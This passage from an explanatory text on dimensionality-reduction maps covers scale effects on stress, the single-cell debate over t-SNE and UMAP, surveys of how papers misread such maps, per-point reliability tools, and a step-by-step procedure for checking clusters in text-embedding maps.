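Doubling all the positions on map 1 doesn't change what a reader can learn from it, but it raises the map's stress from 0.14 to 0.50, which makes it look much worse than map 2. A perfect map has a stress of 0, and the same map enlarged by a factor of *a* has a stress of (*a* − 1)², which is 81 at ten times the size. A map shrunk to a single dot always has a stress of 1.

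In *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence*, Smelser, Gunaratne and colleagues (2025) used 24 data sets, including several collections of text, to test how much a map's size affects its stress. They compared points scattered at random in a square with maps made by multidimensional scaling (MDS). MDS arranges points so that map distances match the original ones as closely as possible, so few other methods should have lower stress. But when they enlarged every map tenfold, the random points had lower stress than MDS in nearly 80% of cases. Random points in a small square often start far too close together, so enlarging the square can reduce their stress, while MDS maps start at about the right size and become much less accurate when enlarged.

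Different programs produce maps of very different sizes, so a comparison of their stress scores can depend on little more than the units. Smelser and colleagues could produce all six possible rankings of MDS, t-SNE and random points on a well-known set of iris measurements by resizing the maps. The loss that t-SNE minimises also depends on the map's size, because it calculates the closeness of two points at distance D on the map as 1 ÷ (1 + D²), which has a fixed unit of distance.

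Their remedy is to resize each map to whatever scale gives it the lowest stress. That scale is

α = sum of (original distance × map distance) ÷ sum of (map distance)².

For map 1, α is 607.5 ÷ 504 = 1.21 and the stress becomes 0.12. For map 2, α is 0.86 and the stress becomes 0.19. (The paper prints the sum of squared original distances in the denominator. That would give 0.73 for map 1 and a stress of 0.25, so anyone who programs the formula should use the version above.)

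Another option is the Shepard goodness score, the rank correlation between original distances and map distances, which doesn't depend on the map's size. Smelser and colleagues added more and more noise to maps while resizing them at random. Scores on the measures that don't depend on size mostly got steadily worse, as they should, while ordinary stress scores sometimes improved.

### The dispute over maps of cells

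The sharpest argument about t-SNE and UMAP has been in biology. Single-cell data record the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells, and single-cell papers routinely show the cells on a two-dimensional map. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argued that such maps do more harm than good, even for a first look at the data.

They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the original data, using the Jaccard distance. This is one minus the number of cells the two lists share, divided by the number of different cells in both lists together. If the lists share s cells, it is

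1 − s ÷ (60 − s).

For t-SNE and UMAP, the average distance was consistently above 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than 14 shared cells out of 30. Biologists usually reduce the data to a few dozen dimensions with PCA first, and this step loses many neighbours, but t-SNE and UMAP then lose many too. When Chari and Pachter compared the maps with the PCA data used to make them, the average distance was even higher, above 0.8, which corresponds to fewer than 10 shared cells.

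Larger distances fared badly too. For each cell type, the researchers ranked the other types by their average distance. The rankings on the map had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the original data. They also picked out small groups of cells that were all equally far apart, some groups tightly packed and others widely spread. On the map, the two kinds of group looked the same. (They also cite the figure of 1,842 dimensions for 10,000 cells as a minimum, although that many are sufficient rather than necessary.)

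This can affect which software a laboratory chooses. Laboratories often have to merge measurements made with different equipment, and they judge the merging software by whether cells from both sources mix on the map. Chari and Pachter used two programs to merge the same two sets of pancreas cells. Both programs mixed the cells about equally well in the full data, but on the UMAP maps one appeared to have mixed them and the other to have kept them apart.

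The argument that attracted the most attention came from Chari and Pachter, who built a neural network, Picasso, that arranges cells into any shape the user chooses, and used it to draw an elephant. They then scored the elephant and maps made by t-SNE, UMAP and two-dimensional PCA on how well each preserved the distances between the centres of cell types, and on how well it preserved the spread within each type. PCA did best, and the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better.

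Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, repeated the calculation and got the same results. They disagreed with the conclusion because both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. Biologists mostly want to know which cells belong together, so Lause and colleagues scored the same four kinds of map on the same three data sets using each cell's 10 nearest neighbours.

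| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and elephant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distances between and within cell types | similar to the elephant or worse | PCA best |
| Neighbour class accuracy | above 90% | below 62% |
| Neighbour recall | above 15%, below 40% | below 5% |

Lause and colleagues largely agree with Chari and Pachter about neighbour lists. A recall below 40% means a typical cell loses more than six of its ten nearest neighbours, consistent with Chari and Pachter's figures. Lause and colleagues add that the replacements usually come from nearby and belong to the same cell type. Even a recall of 15% is far above chance, since ten random neighbours from 10,000 cells would give a recall of 0.1%.

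The labels may be biased, because the original studies assigned cell types by clustering the data, and a clustering method that relies on nearest neighbours would favour maps that do so too. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated cells whose true types they knew. PCA again did best on distances, while only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types.

Lause and colleagues also make a weaker argument based on silhouette scores, which were much higher for cell types on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the original data. They took this as a sign that the original distances suffer from having too many dimensions and may not be worth preserving. That may be right, but t-SNE also raises the score of barely separated clusters, as it did with the impostor data sets, so a higher score on the map is not evidence that the map is accurate.

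The results on labels also differ. Chari and Pachter predicted cells' labels from their 50 nearest neighbours and found that the map always did worse than the higher-dimensional data. Lause and colleagues used ten neighbours and found that t-SNE and UMAP did about as well as the original data or better. Both results can be correct, because the two papers used different datasets and numbers of neighbours. For example, a cell type with fewer than 50 members would be harder to label correctly in the first test than in the second.

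Both sides accept that two-dimensional maps distort distances and that nobody should use map positions as data for further calculations. They disagree about whether to draw the maps at all. Lause and colleagues recommend using them to form hypotheses, which should then be tested on the full data. The elephant comparison is good evidence against reading distances between cell types from a map. It doesn't refute using maps to form hypotheses, because its measure doesn't distinguish an elephant from a map with over 90% class accuracy, and so leaves out what most biologists look for.

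De Bodt and colleagues give examples of such hypotheses from their own work. A map of research abstracts showed clusters of retracted papers, which nobody had looked for, and other maps revealed duplicated samples and wrong labels. They also point out that clustering attracts less criticism than maps, although it arguably distorts more because it reduces every item to the name of its group.

The percentages for cells don't carry over to text embeddings or to the vectors inside language models, which have different dimensions, clusters and noise. Chari and Pachter found that maps generally lost more neighbours as the number of cells grew, and a map of a million documents may well preserve a smaller share of exact neighbours than a map of a thousand. Anyone with the original vectors can measure a text map's recall directly, without labels.

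### How published work reads maps

Researchers often use maps for the tasks maps suit least. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. The text compared clusters on the map in 65% of the papers and gave meaning to its regions or directions in 48%, but compared individual points in only 11% and discussed outliers in 7%.

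Most of the 71 papers used PCA, where distances and axes have some meaning, so the 65% isn't an error rate. Cashman and colleagues describe misreadings as common but don't count them. Their examples include papers that interpret the distance between clusters on maps that don't preserve it. Others label the axes "UMAP1" and "UMAP2" as if the two directions measured something, or divide a map into quarters and treat each as a cluster. Many papers also misuse PCA by looking for clusters on its maps, where separate clusters can overlap.

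The most common use of a map in these papers was to confirm something. In one, a team measured honey with an electronic sensor and took the separation of the points on a PCA map as proof that the sensor could identify which flowers the honey came from. Cashman and colleagues suggest training a classifier on the full measurements instead. A classifier can use every dimension, and its accuracy on new samples directly measures how well the flowers can be identified from the sensor's readings.

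Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis tools. Of these, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, and 44% of all the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. One paper justified its choice by calling t-SNE stable because its optimisation is non-convex. Non-convexity is in fact a reason to expect less stability, because non-convex losses can have many local minima.

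The researchers sorted the uses of a map into seven tasks and judged from earlier experiments which methods suit each one.

| Task | Better suited |
| --- | --- |
| Finding an item's neighbours | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Finding clusters | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Finding outliers | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Comparing distances between items | PCA, MDS |
| Comparing distances between clusters | PCA, MDS |
| Judging how separate known classes are | PCA, MDS |
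| Comparing the density of clusters | PCA, MDS |

Papers mostly used suitable methods for the first three tasks but did so much less often for the other four, because they chose t-SNE or UMAP regardless of the task. UMAP had the highest rate of misuse. The pattern was similar in papers published after 2016 and after 2019, when two widely read guides to t-SNE and UMAP appeared.

These counts depend on the table, parts of which are questionable. Jeon and colleagues recommend t-SNE for outliers based on a user study, despite the proof that it can't show extreme ones. The recommendation probably holds for an item on the edge of a cluster but not for one far from everything. PCA is also unreliable for distances between clusters if the clusters differ in a direction with little variance, as in the earlier example of fraud reports. A method that is "better suited" than another may still be poor.

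Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who use such maps and eight who study the methods. Several users thought reviewers would not criticize them for using t-SNE or UMAP, so they had little reason to choose anything else or to read the warnings. Jeon and colleagues therefore propose, with some reluctance, that software should choose the method and settings for the user's task. This would prevent some errors, but users would learn even less about what their maps leave out.

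### Finding the unreliable points

A single score for a whole map hides where the errors are. Several newer tools score each point separately. One of them, scDEED, comes from Xia, Lee and Li (2024), in *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings*. For each cell, it takes the nearest half of all the other cells and makes two lists, both containing distances on the map:

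- distances to the cell's nearest neighbours in the original data, in their original order
- distances to its nearest neighbours on the map, from nearest to farthest

The cell's reliability score is the correlation between the two lists. If the map keeps the neighbours in their original order, the lists are identical and the score is 1. For document A in the earlier example, the three nearest documents in the original space are B, D and E. On map 1 they are 4, 1 and 6 units away, so the first list is (4, 1, 6). The second list is (1, 4, 6), and the correlation is 0.29. On map 2 the lists are (2, 10, 11) and (2, 3, 10), and the correlation is 0.67.

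To decide which scores are too low, scDEED shuffles each gene's values among the cells, so that no cell has meaningful neighbours, and makes a new map. It labels a real cell dubious if its score is at or below the 5th percentile of the shuffled scores, and trustworthy if it is at or above the 95th. The user can then try different settings and keep those that give the fewest dubious cells.

Xia and colleagues applied this to 24,985 cells from the freshwater animal Hydra. In the original study's t-SNE map, which used a perplexity of 40, 4.77% of cells were dubious. One type of nerve cell appeared as two clusters, one of them made up of dubious cells, although gene activity in the two was almost indistinguishable. At a perplexity of 230, only 0.51% of cells were dubious and the two clusters merged.

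A cell is labelled "trustworthy" if its neighbours are clearly better than random, which is a weaker standard than the word suggests. At the better setting, 99.1% of cells met it. The score also covers half of the collection, more than 12,000 cells in this case, so a cell could lose all ten of its nearest neighbours and still pass. The tool is useful for finding points in the wrong part of the map, but much less useful for checking whether a point's immediate neighbours are the right ones.

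*Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă, 2026) presents a software package, distortions, that measures how much a map stretches the data around each point. The method is based on an idea from cartography. A small circle drawn on a globe becomes an ellipse on a flat map, and the ellipse's shape shows the local stretching. The package estimates such an ellipse for every point and draws it in place of the usual dot. If an ellipse is three times as wide as it is high, 3 millimetres across the map at that point represents the same distance in the data as 1 millimetre up or down.

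One test used 500 points from each of two Gaussian clusters in a plane, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. UMAP made the clusters about the same size, although the data were already two-dimensional and needed no distortion. The ellipses were much smaller in the wide cluster, which correctly indicated that UMAP had compressed it relative to the other. On a map of 2,683 blood cells, the ellipses differed systematically between cell types, so a centimetre represented different distances in the data on different parts of the map. When the user moves the mouse over a region, the package redraws it with the local stretching removed.

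The ellipses describe how the map stretches the data, but they fail where items that were neighbours in the data end up far apart on the map, so the package has a separate function that flags those items. The ellipses also depend on choices such as how many neighbours to use for the estimate and where to cut off extreme values.

*FADEx* (Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to work with any mapping method, likewise estimates the local stretching at each point. It also calculates which input features contribute most to the point's position. This is more helpful when the features are ages or prices than when they are the coordinates of a text embedding, which people usually can't interpret.

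Perturbation can also reveal tears. The test changes one item's vector slightly in several directions, finds the item's best position on the map each time while all other points stay fixed, and records the largest jump. For example, if football and finance form separate clusters, an article that is half about each may fit in either cluster, and a tiny change in its vector can determine which. A reader who sees the article deep in the football cluster would not guess that it almost landed among the finance articles, but a large jump shows this. A small jump is less informative, because a point can stay in place beside the wrong neighbours.

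### When expected groups don't appear

If a group the analyst expected doesn't appear on a map, that is also only weak evidence that the group is missing from the data. Bergam and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 in which t-SNE failed to show the clusters in well-clustered real data, even after reasonable tuning.

*Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) locates the fault by splitting the method into two stages. In the first, t-SNE or UMAP identifies each item's neighbours and sets the strength of the links between them. In the second, it places the points. The paper scores the first stage before the program draws anything. An item's precision is the weight of its links to items with the same label, divided by the weight of all its links. Suppose a recipe's links to other recipes have a total weight of 2.5, and its only other link, to a tax form, has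 a weight of 0.5. Its precision is 2.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.83.

If precision is low, the links don't reflect the labels, and no arrangement of the points based on those links is likely to separate the groups. The labels may not match the data, or the number of neighbours may be wrong. If precision is high and the groups still don't appear, the placement of the points may be at fault. Precision alone favours very short neighbour lists, so the researchers also measure recall, here the share of all items with the same label that an item is linked to. A group with perfect precision can still break into pieces on the map because its items have too few links to each other.

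### A checking procedure

Suppose a company has embedded 10,000 messages from customers, and a t-SNE map shows an island of 300 messages that are mostly about refunds.

1. **State the question.** "Are refund messages a distinct group?" is a question about neighbours, and t-SNE is a reasonable place to start. "Are refunds closer to delivery problems than to billing?" is a question about distances between groups. The analyst should answer that one from the original vectors and needn't make a map at all.

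2. **Compare neighbours in the original space.** For each message on the island, find its ten nearest neighbours among the original vectors and count how many are also on the island. A random set of 300 messages would contain about 3% of them. If the island contains 90%, it reflects the embedding. The analyst should also read some of the neighbours, because the embedding itself may have grouped messages by length or tone. Neighbour recall for the whole map, at k = 10 and again at k = 100, shows whether the map is accurate for single messages or only for larger groups.

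3. **Vary the seed and the settings.** The seed is the number that determines a program's random choices. Run the map with several seeds and with perplexities of, say, 10, 30 and 100, and see whether the same messages stay together. An island that appears at only one setting needs a good explanation. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it seems if the software starts every run from the same PCA layout, so some runs should start from random positions.

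4. **Plot shuffled data.** Shuffle each coordinate separately among the messages, which keeps the values but breaks the connections between coordinates, and map the result with the same settings. If the model's vectors have length one, rescale the shuffled ones as well. Islands on this map come from the method. The test is easy to pass, though. Real embeddings nearly always have more structure than shuffled ones, and a map that looks different from the shuffled one may still have split a continuous group in two.

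5. **Mark the distorted points.** Colour each point by its own neighbour recall, or use one of the tools above. If most of the island's points have low scores, its shape and position mean little. A published map should include these marks, along with the method, perplexity and starting layout, which many papers in Cashman and colleagues' sample left out.

6. **Confirm the finding without the map.** The analyst could write down what defines a refund message, have people label a fresh sample, and test whether a classifier trained on the full vectors recognises them. The fresh sample matters. Take 1,000 random numbers from a single bell curve, split them at the mean, and test whether the two halves differ. Their averages are 1.6 standard deviations apart, and a t-test gives a value of about 42, where anything above 2 usually counts as significant. The numbers form one group, and the test only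 detects the cut. Testing an island on the same messages that revealed it has the same flaw.
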